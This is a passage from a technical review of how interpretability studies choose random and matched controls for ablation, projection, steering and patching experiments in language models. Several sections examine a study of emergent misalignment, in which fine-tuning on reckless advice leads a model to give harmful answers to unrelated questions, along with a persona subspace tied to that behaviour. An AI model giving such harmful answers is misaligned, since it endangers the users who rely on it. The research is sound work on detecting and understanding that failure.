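The researchers divided these heads into three groups: those on both lists, those chosen only for their attention, and those chosen only for their output. They then zeroed between 5 and 30 heads from one group at a time. They selected the heads on one dataset and ran this test on another, which separates selection from testing more strictly than splitting a single dataset does.

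In all four models, removing heads chosen only for their output had about the same effect on accuracy as removing random heads. A fifth model, LLaVA-OneVision-7B, shows the pattern clearly. The table gives its accuracy on two-image questions, in percentage points relative to the random controls. Without ablation, the model answered 76.1 percent of these questions correctly.

| Group | 5 heads removed | 30 heads removed |
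|---|---|---|
| On both lists | −12.3 | −21.3 |
| Attention only | −1.1 | −13.2 |
| Output only | −0.3 | −1.7 |

The heads chosen only for their output do draw information from the right image. In the four main models, they gave it two to four times as much attention as random heads from the same layers did. Removing that image's contribution from their outputs cut the trained network's success rate roughly in half. The ablations suggest that the models make little use of this information, but it could also be redundant, because the heads that are on both lists carry information about the same image and were left in place. Removing those heads first and then testing the output-only heads would show whether one group can replace the other.

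Park and colleagues used few controls and matched them only loosely, drawing three random sets of each size from the whole model. With only three sets, a test against the null distribution could not give a p-value below 0.25. For LLaVA-OneVision-7B, they instead compared the model's answers after removing the heads on both lists with its answers after removing each random set. The difference was significant against all three sets in 24 of 30 combinations of group size and number of images. This test accounts for chance differences between questions but not for variation between possible control sets.

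The random sets also did not match the candidates by layer. The output-only group partly controls for this, because many of its heads come from the same middle layers as the heads on both lists, and removing them did little damage. Layer position alone is therefore unlikely to explain the large effect.

It is less clear that a head needs both properties to matter. The researchers removed the heads that were on both lists in order of attention rank. In InternVL3.5-8B, the first five ranked 1, 2, 3, 4 and 7 by attention, while the first five in the attention-only group ranked 5, 6, 12, 13 and 15. The first group therefore had higher attention scores as well as more informative outputs. In the same model, with five or more images, removing 25 or more attention-only heads did at least as much damage as removing the same number of heads that were on both lists. Comparing groups with equal attention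 scores would better test whether the output ranking adds anything.

### A result that depends on where the effect is read

Eftekharizadeh compared selected components with random ones matched on layer and kind, and found that the selected components' advantage depended heavily on the readout. In early development work on Qwen3-1.7B, Eftekharizadeh ranked 476 components by how much of a misleading cue's effect on the answer they carried. The top 24 recovered 91 percent of the effect, 2.85 times as much as the matched random components. The random components therefore recovered about 32 percent, so recovering much of the effect did not require choosing the top-ranked ones.

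That result came from 35 questions and a readout at a single position. When the study scored the whole sequence instead, the advantage fell from 2.85 times to 1.28 times, and one random component alone reproduced 104 percent of the full effect. This may be because scoring many positions gives components that matter for text in general more chances to affect the result. Controls matched on generic importance could test this explanation, but the study matched its controls only on layer and kind of component.

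The study then applied the method to the model's explanation of its answer. The selected components had 2.42 times the effect of the random ones on one set of questions but only 1.85 times on an independent set, below the required minimum of 2. The effect was also only 0.57 times its spread, and the study required at least 2 here too. When the signal is this weak, a ratio close to one could mean that many components contribute to the effect or that the measurement is too noisy to distinguish them. Eftekharizadeh therefore takes a failed control to mean that the causal claim is "not established", not that the explanation makes no use of the cue.

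A ratio to the average control also doesn't show how much the controls vary. In the null distribution from the context-grounding audit, a set with twice the average effect would be only 1.3 standard deviations above the average. If every control had an effect within a few percent of the average, the same ratio would be strong evidence. Reporting each control's effect alongside the ratio lets readers distinguish these cases.

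## Controls that match the direction or subspace

When a researcher removes a subspace from the whole stream, by replacing x with x − Px, the controls have to be other subspaces instead of other components. If behaviour changes, the subspace may carry something the behaviour depends on, or any similar disturbance might have changed it too. The usual control repeats the intervention with a random direction, but this is weak for an ablation because there is almost nothing to remove along a random direction.

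### How little a random direction removes

Take a stream vector x with d entries and a unit vector v that is equally likely to point in any direction. The squares of v's entries sum to one, and by symmetry each has the same expected value, which must be 1/d. The product of two different entries averages zero, because flipping the sign of one entry gives an equally likely vector. The expected squared projection is therefore

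E[(vᵀx)²] = ‖x‖²/d

A random subspace of k dimensions contains k such directions at right angles, and their squared projections add up:

E‖Px‖² = (k/d)‖x‖²

This holds for every x, however the activations are distributed. The table compares a random direction in a stream of 5,120 dimensions with two directions that the model uses more. One carries 5 percent of the stream's norm, and the other carries 5 percent of its squared norm.

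| Direction removed | Share of squared norm (%) | Share of length (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.02 | 1.4 |
| Carries 5% of the length | 0.25 | 5 |
| Carries 5% of the squared norm | 5 | 22 |

In squared norm, the second direction removes about 13 times as much as the random one, and the third removes 256 times as much. Drawing more random directions would not produce a match for the third, since the chance that a random direction holds 5 percent of the squared norm is below 10⁻⁵⁰. A random subspace would need 256 dimensions to remove that much on average, and it would no longer match the tested direction in rank.

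Removing a random direction v has an equally small effect on the readout. It changes the stream's component along the tested direction u by −(vᵀx)(uᵀv), which averages −uᵀx/d. If the toy model's stream had 5,120 dimensions, removing a random direction just before the readout would lower R by 0.001 on average, while removing u lowers it by 5. The same calculation applies to a control on one component's write, with cᵢ in place of x.

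*Geometric Evolution Maps* (Henry, 2026) reports a very large ratio, mostly because of this arithmetic. The study covers 17 concepts, such as sentiment and negation, in 29 language models. For each concept, Henry took the difference between the average stream vectors of sentences with and without it, removed that direction, and measured how far apart the two groups of sentences were at the final layer. Across 472 combinations of model and concept, the separation fell by 66.3 percent on average, compared with 0.07 percent for random directions. The median ratio between the two reductions was 2,552.

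Henry does not treat this ratio as an effect size. The denominator, the average random reduction, was within a factor of four of 1/d in every model, so it mostly reflects the width of the stream. Doubling the width roughly doubled the ratio. The Gemma models had the highest ratio in an earlier pilot, which Henry took as a sign of unusually precise encoding, but the lowest in the larger study.

Henry instead counts how often the concept direction had a larger effect than all ten random draws, which it did in every one of the 472 combinations. Ten draws cannot give a p-value below 1/11 for any single combination, but results this consistent are unlikely to be due to chance. However, the count leaves out 21 combinations in which removing the concept direction did not reduce the separation at all. The test is also easy to pass, because in a wide residual stream a direction that reduced the separation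 by only 1 percent would almost certainly beat ten random ones.

The choice of readout also favours a large effect. The concept direction is the difference between two averages, so removing it at the layer that defines it necessarily makes those averages equal. The final-layer figure then depends on how much of the separation later layers restore. Henry did not measure whether the ablation changed the text the models generate.

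### Equal rank

A control subspace with the same number of dimensions as the subspace being tested can still differ from it in how much it holds. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) shows how much this difference can matter. Emergent misalignment occurs when fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as reckless financial advice, makes it give harmful answers to unrelated questions.

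Nadaf looked for a cause in a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model before fine-tuning it on bad advice. Nadaf ran the model on the same response twice, once after a prompt describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after a prompt describing the speaker as cautious. The differences in the residual stream between the two runs defined a "persona" subspace of up to four dimensions at each of three layers. Nadaf projected these subspaces out of the stream throughout fine-tuning, then removed the projection for the evaluation.

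The projection reduced the fine-tuned model's rate of misaligned answers from 27.7 percent to zero (none of 2,100 answers). Projecting out random subspaces of the same rank at the same layers left the rate at 27.5 percent, a relative reduction of 0.7 percent (95 percent confidence interval: −7.0 to +7.6 percent).

By the k/d formula, a random four-dimensional subspace holds 0.08 percent of the squared norm in this model's 5,120-dimensional stream. The persona subspace holds more. Nadaf planned to rely on a different intervention if the median projection onto every persona direction was below 5 percent of the stream's typical length. This did not happen, so at least one direction reached that level, which corresponds to about 13 times a random direction's share of the squared norm. As Nadaf acknowledges, the comparison therefore cannot show whether the effect is specific to this subspace or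 would occur with any subspace that the model measurably uses. The study did not run a control matched on usage.

The control also used only one random draw, since all three training runs in the random condition repeated the fine-tuning with the same random subspaces. The interval therefore does not include variation between subspaces, and a p-value based on one draw cannot be lower than 1/2. This matters less than the missing match, because further random draws would hold nearly as little.

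The persona subspace overlaps with a known direction for the model's default assistant character, with an average cosine of 0.565, so removing the subspace might have eliminated misaligned answers simply by weakening that character. When Nadaf took out the overlap before projecting, the rate of misaligned answers was still zero. It is still possible that the projection removed the model's ability to represent a bad character at all, since the fine-tuned model also stopped giving the reckless financial advice it had been trained on.

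### Adding a vector and removing one

Adding av to the residual stream x, where v is a unit vector, moves x by |a|, regardless of v and x. When added, a control vector of the same length therefore produces a change of the same size. Projecting v out of x moves x by |vᵀx|, which depends on both v and x. Matching vector lengths does not match the size of this change, because the length of the vector that defines the direction has no effect on a projection.

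Nadaf used the first kind of match in a second experiment, which added a persona direction to the original model without fine-tuning. The control was a random vector of the same length. In the table, the dose is the length of the added vector as a fraction of the residual stream's typical length. An answer counts as misaligned only if it is also coherent.

| Dose | Misaligned, persona (%) | Coherent, persona (%) | Misaligned, random (%) | Coherent, random (%) |
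|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 5.6 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| 0.30 | 45.4 | 98.1 | 0 | 100 |
| 0.50 | 5.4 | 4.7 | 1.6 | 86.9 |

The last row shows that changes of equal size can affect the model very differently. At a dose of 0.50, the persona direction left hardly any answers coherent, while the random vector left 86.9 percent coherent. Later components are evidently more sensitive to the persona direction, so the random vector may have had no effect at 0.30 only because it disturbed the model less.

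Comparing different doses helps with this problem. The random vector at 0.50 spoiled more answers than the persona direction did at 0.30, but it produced 1.6 percent misaligned answers, compared with 45.4 percent for the persona direction. Matching the two vectors on damage to coherence would therefore still leave a large difference in misalignment. As with the removal experiment, this evidence comes from one random draw.

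### Equal removed norm

Just as a control for an added vector can add one of equal length, a matched control for an ablation would remove the same amount from each token's stream vector. A random direction cannot do this because the stream vector has too small a component along it. Suppose the stream vector x has length 100, with projections of 22.4 onto the tested direction and 1.4 onto a random one. Subtracting 22.4 along the random direction would match the amounts, but it would change that projection from 1.4 to −21, so the control would mostly add something new instead of removing what was there.

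The researcher has to find control directions onto which the activations already have projections of similar size. Matching the average squared projection over tokens is easier than matching the projection at every token, but it can hide large differences. For example, the projection onto one direction might be 2 at every token, while the projection onto another is 20 at one token in a hundred and 0 elsewhere. Both have an average squared projection of 4, but removing the second direction changes the activations much more at a few tokens.

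Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training*, used controls matched on removed energy, meaning squared norm, to test whether models trained on both images and text use visual representations when the input is only text. In one such model, Chameleon-7B, they took the difference between the average embeddings of text tokens and image tokens and removed that direction from the residual stream in the first eight layers. They measured the change in accuracy on symbolic tasks, such as evaluating logical expressions, minus the change on spatial tasks, such as following directions on a grid. A positive value means accuracy fell more on the spatial tasks.

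The readout was +15.2 percentage points for the tested direction and −1.9 ± 3.6 points for the energy-matched controls, a gap of 4.8 standard deviations. The amount of energy removed therefore does not explain the result. The reported p-value, below 0.0001, is less secure because it assumes that the control effects follow a normal distribution. Getting a p-value that low by counting the controls with an effect at least as large as the tested direction's would take about 10,000 draws. The paper also reports an effect of 32.0 points for the same layers in its main comparison, so the 15.2 points are better compared with their own controls than taken as the size of the effect.

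For most of the other models in the study, the only controls were random directions of equal length. Every direction has length one, so this is the same as the plain random control from the start of the section. For the largest Qwen model, the tested direction's effect was 262.5 standard deviations above the random average. Zhang and colleagues attribute this figure to the small spread of the random effects and use it only to decide whether the model passes. The spread is probably small because, by the k/d calculation, removing a random direction takes out almost nothing, so the effect is nearly the same every time.

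A control direction can match the tested direction in removed norm and still matter less to later components. For example, a direction can hold a large, constant value that no component reads, and removing it would change little apart from the normalisation scale.

### Drawing from the activations' covariance

Another way to find controls that hold more is to draw them from the covariance matrix Σ of the activations, which describes how much the stream varies in each direction. If z is a vector of independent standard normal numbers, then

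v = Σ^(1/2)z, scaled to length one

tends to point where the stream varies most. Suppose all the variance were spread evenly over 20 of the 5,120 dimensions. Every draw would lie within those 20 dimensions and carry 5 percent of the variance on average, 256 times as much as a uniformly random direction.

Σ describes deviations from the average activation, so it suits a mean ablation. Projecting out a direction also removes the average activation's component along it, so the draws should then use the average of xxᵀ instead. Individual draws still vary in how much of the activation lies along them, so a strict comparison would also keep only draws whose removed norm is close to that of the tested direction.

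Covariance draws do not control for how strongly later components respond. In *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams*, Guda (2026) found that in 18 models the output direction of the token about to be predicted was nearly at right angles to the main axes of variation in the stream. Covariance draws would therefore tend to miss this direction, and a tested direction close to it could beat every draw just by changing the logits directly. Guda also found that low-variance directions, which the draws rarely sample, matter for later computation.

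Choosing controls with the same projection onto the output direction would remove this advantage. But if the tested subspace works mainly by writing to the output, this matching would also remove the effect under study. Matching components on their direct effects has the same problem.

### Shuffled labels

Researchers usually choose a direction by fitting it to labelled examples, and the fitting method is itself biased towards some parts of the residual stream. To control for this, they can shuffle the labels, repeat the whole fitting procedure and ablate the new direction. Doing this for many shuffles gives a null distribution of ablation effects.

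The distribution of these control directions depends on the method. If the direction is the difference between the means of n₁ target examples and n₀ contrast examples, then under shuffled labels this difference has mean zero and covariance (1/n₁ + 1/n₀)Σ, so the control directions resemble covariance draws. A linear discriminant, another common method, multiplies the difference by Σ⁻¹ to give less weight to high-variance directions. If Σ is treated as fixed, the covariance of the shuffled directions is then proportional to Σ⁻¹, so they favour directions in which the stream varies least, and controls made for one of these methods would be wrong for the other.

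Nadaf's study illustrates the value of this kind of control, although it shuffled training data and worked with directions in the space of the model's weights. It measured the cosine between the first step of fine-tuning on a dataset and the direction that most increases the model's preference for misaligned answers.

| Source of the training step | Cosine |
|---|---|
| Random | 0.000003 |
| Insecure code | 0.0194 |
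| The same code, framed as educational | 0.0179 |
| Harmless chat | 0.0235 |
| Insecure code with prompts and answers mismatched | 0.0317 |

A step on insecure code has a cosine with the misalignment direction nearly 7,000 times that of a random step. The cosine is higher for harmless chat and higher still for the mismatched data, so its size is not evidence that the data's bad content matters. Nadaf bases the conclusion on the paired difference between the two framings of the same code, which is only about 0.0014.

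Shuffling also requires enough items to shuffle. Nadaf tested whether the persona subspaces were distinct from writing-style subspaces by shuffling the labels of eight subspaces, four of each type. Eight subspaces can be split into two groups of four in only 70 ways, so the p-value could not fall much below 1/70, however clear the distinction was.

A direction that outperforms those fitted to shuffled labels carries something associated with the true labels, but not necessarily the concept the researcher had in mind. For instance, if the target sentences are also longer than the contrast sentences, shuffling the labels breaks their link with length as well, and the model might use only the length. A direction fitted by optimising the readout can also act through a dormant pathway, as in Makelov and colleagues' patching experiments.

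### Specific damage and necessity

A direction can pass a strict control even if removing it leaves its information in the stream. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) demonstrates this with linear probes, simple classifiers that predict a variable from a model's activations. In one example, the stream stores a variable y twice, as h = (y, y), and the probe reads the first copy. Removing the probe's direction leaves (0, y). The model then fails if later components read the first copy, although y is still available, and is unaffected if they read the second, although it depends on y. A newly fitted probe would recover y in both cases.

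Jiang trained small transformers, recurrent networks and state-space models such as Mamba on three artificial tasks: tracking whether a string contained an odd or even number of ones (parity), combining permutations, and tracking the depth of nested brackets. After removing one probe direction from a layer, Jiang fitted a new probe to what was left. In 58 of 60 models, the new probe's accuracy was within 0.02 of the original probe's.

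On the bracket task, removing the direction lowered the transformer's accuracy by nearly a third, yet the refitted probe still scored 1.000. Jiang also removed random directions whose projection variance was within 20 percent of the probe direction's. Across all the cases tested, removing these directions reduced the accuracy above chance by at most a fraction of 0.004. The damage was therefore specific to the probe's direction, but because the refitted probe could still recover the information, the experiment did not show what would happen if the model lost it.

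A small effect can be just as misleading. In a pretrained Mamba model fine-tuned on parity, removing the probe direction lowered accuracy by only 0.02 percent. But that direction held about as much energy as a random one, so removing it barely changed the activations. Jiang interprets single-direction results only when the direction holds at least three times the energy of a random one.

To test necessity, Jiang used amnesic probing, which Elazar and colleagues introduced in 2021. The researcher fits a linear probe, removes its direction, fits another probe to what remains, and repeats until no linear probe beats chance. Removing all these directions while the model runs tests whether it can still perform the task without any linearly readable information about the variable. Jiang compared the result with removing random subspaces of the same dimension. The table gives the drop in accuracy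 as a fraction of the accuracy above chance.

| Task and model | Dimensions removed | k/d (%) | Loss, probe subspace | Loss, random subspace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity, small transformer | 96 of 128 | 75 | 0.945 | 0.001 |
| Brackets, small transformer | 32 of 128 | 25 | 0.829 | 0.038 |
| Brackets, small transformer | 100 of 128 | 78 | 0.932 | 0.586 |
| Parity, Pythia-160M | 256 of 768 | 33 | 0.71 | 0.024 |

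Equal rank is a much stronger match here than in the persona study, because k is a large fraction of d. On the parity task, removing a random subspace took away three quarters of the small transformer's squared norm on average but had almost no effect on performance, so the drop from removing the probe subspace is not due to the size of the removal alone. On the bracket task, removing 100 dimensions greatly reduced performance regardless of which subspace was removed, so Jiang relies on the comparison at 32 dimensions.

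The method can also show that a model does not need a linearly readable form of the variable at a given layer. In one training run of a small Mamba model on parity, removing 23 directions lowered a new probe's score to 0.514, where chance is 0.5, without reducing the model's accuracy. But the procedure may leave a nonlinear trace of the variable, and in the pretrained models the probe fell to chance in only 4 of 16 cases before Jiang stopped at 256 directions.

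### From the subspace back to its writers

These controls can validate the subspace but cannot identify which components wrote into it. In the toy model, u would pass the test for equal removed norm, because removing 5 from a direction that the readout ignores has no effect. But projecting out u removes every component's write along it. Nadaf's projections likewise remove whatever the embedding and all earlier heads and MLPs have written into the persona subspace.

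Attributing the effect to component i requires removing only Pcᵢ, the part of its output cᵢ that lies in the shared subspace, and comparing the result with two controls. The first control removes other components' outputs in the same subspace, which tests whether component i matters more than the others. The second removes parts of cᵢ that lie in other subspaces but have the same length as Pcᵢ, which tests whether this subspace matters more than the rest of what component i writes.

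## Controls that match the task or the input

Removing a set of components can have a larger effect than removing any matched control set, even if the components have no particular connection to the behaviour under study, because their removal may impair the model on any task. Researchers can test for this by removing the same components on a different task or different inputs. The context-grounding audit tested its heads on fact recall as well as on contradictory prompts.

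### The specificity contrast

Let Δ_target be the fall in the readout on the task of interest when component i is removed, and Δ_control the fall on a control task. The specific effect is the difference:

Sᵢ = Δ_target − Δ_control

In the toy model, the contrast prompts can serve as the control task.

| Component set to zero | Fall in R on target prompts | Fall in R on contrast prompts | Specific effect |
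|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| B | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B, with C frozen | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| E | −3 | −3 | 0 |

On target prompts, removing A has six times the effect of removing B, but A's effect does not depend on the prompt type. The model still cannot answer target prompts correctly without A.

The contrast assumes that equal damage would lower the readout equally on both tasks. Whether it would depends on the choice of readout and its starting value on each task. Suppose two tasks each have only two possible answers, and removing a component lowers R, the difference between the answers' log-probabilities, by 3 on both tasks.

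| Readout | Fall on a task that starts at R = 6 | Fall on a task that starts at R = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in log-probability | 3 | 3 |
| Log-probability of the right answer | 0.05 nats | 1.81 nats |
| Probability of the right answer | 4.5 points | 61.2 points |

The first task's ceiling is the only reason the component seems to have a specific effect of 57 points on the second task when measured by probability. Measuring accuracy is even more misleading, because the model still answers the first task correctly but switches to the wrong answer on the second. A floor causes a similar problem, since a model that already gets every question wrong cannot lose any accuracy.

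A ceiling effect can also hide a real difference. Merin (2026), in *Copied, Mixed or Computed?*, tested whether the activations of Qwen2.5-7B hold the result of a calculation or only a mixture of its inputs. If they hold the result, the sum should be easier to read from them than the difference on addition problems, and the reverse should be true on matched subtraction problems. Averaging the two advantages cancels any constant tendency for sums to be easier to read. The test should have passed at the token before the model wrote the result, but the average advantage in probe accuracy was only 0.017. Probes could read even random functions of the two numbers there with 99 to 100 percent accuracy, which left almost no room for the right result to score higher. Merin then measured how much of the activations' variance each candidate explained after removing what copies of the inputs could account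 for. With this measure, the test passed on new problems in Qwen and in a second model.

Rescaling the readouts does not always make them comparable. *Reading Without a Reader* (Saldaña Ulloa, 2026) tested whether ablations damage a model's comprehension and its text production separately. A few ablations did far more damage than the rest, and after any linear rescaling the contrast between the two types of damage mostly reflected whichever was larger. Converting the damage to ranks solved this but limited how extreme any result could be, so a test covering many components lost its statistical power.

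The two readouts also shared a term. If a, b and c are the log-probabilities of the target word, a competitor and the model's top choice, comprehension was measured as a − b and production as a − c. Changes in a alone explained 57 percent of the variance in comprehension damage and 96 percent of the variance in production damage, so the two were bound to rise and fall together. Saldaña Ulloa withdrew the claim that they were coupled. Subtracting one readout from the other would remove the target word, because (a − b) − (a − c) = c − b. Taking the two readouts from separate prompts avoids both problems.

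### Copying against arithmetic

Huang combined a specificity contrast with matched component controls in GPT-2 Small, using a correctly placed hook. The target task was again completing a repeated list of four words, and the control task was adding two numbers from 1 to 20. The model got 99.5 percent of the copying prompts right and none of the sums, so Huang measured the log-probability of the correct answer instead of accuracy.

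Huang used half of the 200 copying prompts to choose the five heads with the largest effects and the other half to test them. For comparison, Huang drew 1,000 random sets of five heads and 1,000 sets matched by layer. Huang then repeated the procedure on DistilGPT2, which got 90 percent of the copying prompts right and also failed every sum. Effects are in nats.

| | GPT-2 Small | DistilGPT2 |
|---|---|---|
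| Fall on copying, selected heads | 0.412 | 0.586 |
| Fall on copying, random heads | 0.029 | 0.080 |
| Fall on copying, layer-matched heads | 0.051 | 0.054 |
| Specific effect, selected heads | 0.139 | 0.492 |
| Specific effect, random heads | 0.011 | 0.023 |
| p-value of the specific effect | 0.078 | 0.001 |

In both models, removing the selected heads affected copying more than removing any control set. But in GPT-2 Small, the specific effect of 0.139 implies that removing them also lowered the log-probability of the correct sum by 0.273, about two thirds of the fall on copying. When Huang reran the procedure with 500 prompts per task, as planned in advance, the effect on copying again exceeded all the controls, but the specific effect shrank to 0.056 (p = 0.274). Huang concludes that the heads' effect on copying replicates but is not reliably specific. In DistilGPT2, the implied fall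 on arithmetic was only 0.094, and the specific effect was clearly larger than that of the random heads.

The specificity test in GPT-2 was not very sensitive. The middle 90 percent of random sets had specific effects between −0.130 and 0.163, so the selected heads needed an effect of about 0.16 to pass. More prompts would make each estimate more precise but would not remove real differences between heads. The comparison also used only random heads from the whole model, although four of the five selected heads are in the first two layers. The figures are averages over heads removed one at a time, so the test could also have underestimated the specific effect of a copying mechanism with backups.

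Arithmetic is a questionable control task because neither model can do it. GPT-2's average log-probability for the right sum was −7.44. Guessing evenly among the 39 possible sums would give −3.66, so the model often gave plausible numbers little probability. The readout may therefore depend more on whether the model predicts a number at all than on addition. If the heads had passed against this control in GPT-2, as they did in DistilGPT2, that would not show that they leave the model's other abilities intact, since there was no arithmetic ability to damage.

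The same change in logit also affects log-probability differently on the two tasks. A small drop in the right answer's logit lowers its log-probability by 1 − p times as much, where p is the answer's probability. In GPT-2, p was typically about 44 percent for copying but 0.06 percent for arithmetic, so the same small drop in logit would lower the log-probability almost twice as much on arithmetic. This makes it harder to find an effect specific to copying. A better control would be a task with a similar format and a similar starting log-probability that the model can do without copying.

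### When tasks share a mechanism

A control task can also be too similar to the target task. *The Interlingua Hypothesis* (2026) reports that removing the heads most responsible for translation also made a model worse at telling right from wrong answers on a single-language test. Removing the same number of random heads from the same layers lowered performance less. The paper presents this as preliminary evidence that translation shares computations with other tasks. Under the specificity contrast, the same result would count as evidence against the heads being specific to translation.

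Anand, Ilanyan and colleagues, in *Different Heads, Same Fragile Tasks*, found a similar pattern in three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. For each of eight tasks, they ranked the heads that retrieve facts from company filings. Removing the top heads for one task broadly damaged performance on the others. This could happen if the heads retrieve facts in general, or if removing them disrupts any long prompt. A control task with equally long prompts but no retrieval could distinguish between the two explanations.

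Ablations are easier to interpret when removing two different sets of components impairs two different abilities. In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026), removing neurons selected on language tasks caused grammatical errors but largely preserved the models' reasoning. Removing neurons selected on physical reasoning led to wrong conclusions in well-formed sentences. General damage to the model could explain either result alone, but not both. These observations come from reading the outputs qualitatively, so they are weaker evidence than a measured contrast on both tasks.

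### Moving a computation to another prompt

A component can pass the specificity contrast without carrying the information that specifies the task. In experiments on instruction-tuned versions of Qwen, Llama and Mistral with 7 to 8 billion parameters, researchers looked for heads that carry the requested computation, such as whether to pick the largest or smallest of four numbers. They selected heads whose removal damaged performance on one family of prompts more than on any other. In Llama, for example, removing five heads chosen on questions about number properties, such as whether a number is prime, lowered the log-probability of the right answer by 0.545 nats on those questions and by at most 0.014 nats on any other family.

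These heads passed other common tests. A simple classifier predicted from one head's output which property the prompt asked about, with 92 percent accuracy. Restoring another head's original output at the prompt's tokens repaired all the damage from removing that head.

To find out whether a head carries the computation itself, the researchers used activation patching with an extra control:

1. Choose a target prompt and a donor prompt that differ in the requested computation. For example, the target asks for the largest of 3, 5, 7 and 9, and the donor asks for the smallest.
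2. Patch the head's output from the donor run into the target run.
3. Measure how much the log-probability of the donor's answer, 3, rises.
4. Repeat the patch with a different donor that has the same answer but asks for another computation. If the scores move as much as before, the patch carries the answer or some broader feature of the prompt, and not the request for the smallest number.

The last step is the same-answer control. A second control uses a donor that requires the same computation as the target but differs in wording or context. This donor has no new computation to transfer, so the control measures how much a foreign context alone changes the scores.

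The main comparison included eight heads or groups of heads for which restoration repaired at least 70 percent of the damage, and none of them cleanly transferred the computation. Some patches had almost no effect. Patching the Llama head whose restoration repaired all the damage raised the log-probability of the donor's answer by just 0.001. Other patches had large effects that could have been mistaken for a transferred computation, but the controls matched them. Patching five Mistral heads on comparison prompts reduced the share of prompts where the right answer ranked first from 73.0 to 64.5 percent, but the same-answer control reduced it from 72.5 to 60.0 percent. On questions about clock times, patching a Qwen head raised the log-probability of the donor's answer by 1.209, but a donor with the same computation as the target raised it by 1.338.

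Some component may still carry the request despite these failures. The full test covered only about 8 of the 15 combinations of model and prompt family, and the patches may have been too weak to override the target prompt's explicit instruction. In a check of this second possibility, adding a function vector already known to represent a task raised the success rate from 26.7 to 80.0 percent when the prompt left the task open, but had no effect when the prompt asked for the opposite.

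A small model trained to add and subtract showed that an override is possible in principle. In one of three training runs, an edit to the residual stream increased how often the model gave the other operation's answer from 4 to 94 percent, while the strongest control of equal size reached 33 percent. The other two runs did not form a signal strong enough to test. The experiments therefore give good reason not to infer a transferable computation from ablation, probing and restoration, but they are weaker evidence about where in the model that computation is located.

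### Choosing the donor prompt

Donor prompts that differ from the target in one variable at a time can give a clearer result. *Represented Is Not Computed* (2026) studied a transformer whose answers depend on three inputs, N, B and D. The researchers replaced what the output positions received from one token of D with the corresponding vectors from a donor prompt. The model's answer followed the donor when the donor differed in D, but not when it differed in N or B. Patching this route in a single layer produced exactly the donor's answer in 81, 79 and 43 percent of cases across three training runs. These patches are good evidence that the route carries information about D, and the N and B controls make general disruption an unlikely explanation.

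Whether a donor is a suitable control depends on what the component is supposed to carry. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) uses control donors that follow the same rule as the main donor and contain the same number of examples, but with different tokens. Any improvement that remains with these donors cannot depend on the particular tokens. The paper attributes an effect to its circuit only if the main donor does better than both this control and random heads. This test suits a component that carries specific tokens. A component that carries only the abstract rule would work equally well with either donor, so it would fail the test even though it was working correctly.

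Merin designed pairs of prompts in which transferring an intermediate value would produce an answer different from either prompt's own. The model adds or subtracts two digits to get b, then combines b with another number k. Suppose k = 1 and b = 4 in the target prompt, and k = 3 and b = 2 in the donor. Adding k and b gives 5 in both. If a patch moves only b from the donor to the target, the answer should become 1 + 2 = 3. Copying the donor's answer would give 5, so it cannot explain a result of 3.

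When Qwen2.5-7B answered directly, replacing the whole residual stream at the last token of b's equation produced the predicted answer in 87 percent of 1,000 pairs. But that token is one of the digits the model needs to calculate b. Replacing only the directions that encode this digit produced the predicted answer in 88 percent of pairs. Replacing b's directions after removing copies of the inputs did so in 4 percent. The large effect therefore came mostly from replacing an input that the model could still use to calculate b later.

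Merin then replaced the stream after every layer at all five tokens between that equation and the position where the model produces the answer. This gave the predicted answer in at most 0.3 percent of pairs, so b on its own did not pass through those tokens to any appreciable extent. Using prompts with the same answer rules out a transferred answer as an explanation, but it also prevents the test from detecting one. If the model had already worked out the final answer and was carrying it forward, the patch would change nothing. With pairs that had different answers, the patch produced the donor's answer in about 8 percent of cases.

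### An answer's meaning, letter and position

In multiple-choice tests, an intervention can favour the right answer because it favours that answer's letter. Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested this in *What Does Activation Steering Control?* using steering, which adds a direction to the residual stream. They used four models and a dataset that labels behaviour in a given context as taboo, normal or expected. They computed each direction as the average difference between the model's activations on contexts with different labels. In every prompt used to find these directions, A meant taboo, B normal and C expected.

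They then reassigned the letters while keeping each direction fixed. A direction intended to favour "expected" should favour whichever letter now stands for "expected" if it acts on the meaning, but should still favour C if it acts on the letter. The table gives the change in the log-probability margin each way, after subtracting the effect of random vectors of the same length.

| Meanings of A, B and C | Effect following the original letters | Effect following the meanings |
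|---|---|---|
| Taboo, normal, expected (original) | 4.63 | 4.63 |
| Normal, taboo, expected | 3.56 | 0.56 |
| Taboo, expected, normal | 4.13 | 2.18 |
| Expected, normal, taboo | 3.19 | 0.02 |
| Expected, taboo, normal | 3.00 | −0.33 |
| Normal, expected, taboo | 3.07 | −0.97 |

The original assignment is consistent with both explanations. The next three rows each swap two labels, and together they give a rough estimate of how much the letter and the meaning each contribute. If the two effects add, averaging over the three swaps cancels the influence of each on the other's score, leaving 3.63 for the letter and 0.92 for the meaning. Their sum is 4.55, close to the original effect of 4.63, so about four fifths of the apparent success came from the letters.

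Each letter stayed in the same row of the option list throughout these tests, so the effect could have depended on the row rather than the letter. Gao and colleagues therefore varied the order of the rows and replaced A, B and C with X, Y and Z or with 1, 2 and 3. For example, they could list the options as Z for normal, X for expected and Y for taboo, in that order. A direction that originally favoured "expected", letter C and the third row would now favour X if it acts on meaning, Z if it acts on the option's place in the alphabetical sequence, and Y if it acts on the row.

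In Llama, Mistral and Gemma, the letter effect ranged from 0.56 to 2.02, compared with at most 0.53 for meaning and 0.16 for row. In Qwen, meaning had the largest effect (2.20), followed by letter (1.55) and row (1.22). The letter effect was much weaker with the new symbols in every model, so most of it probably depends on the tokens A, B and C rather than an abstract idea of the third option.

The letter effect was also concentrated in a small subspace. Gao and colleagues found the directions in the residual stream that most changed the differences between the letters' logits, and projected the steering vector onto them. This projection had 15.4 percent of the vector's squared length but kept 96.3 percent of the letter effect, while the remainder kept 1.0 percent. When they extracted the steering vector before the prompt listed the options, the letter effect almost disappeared.

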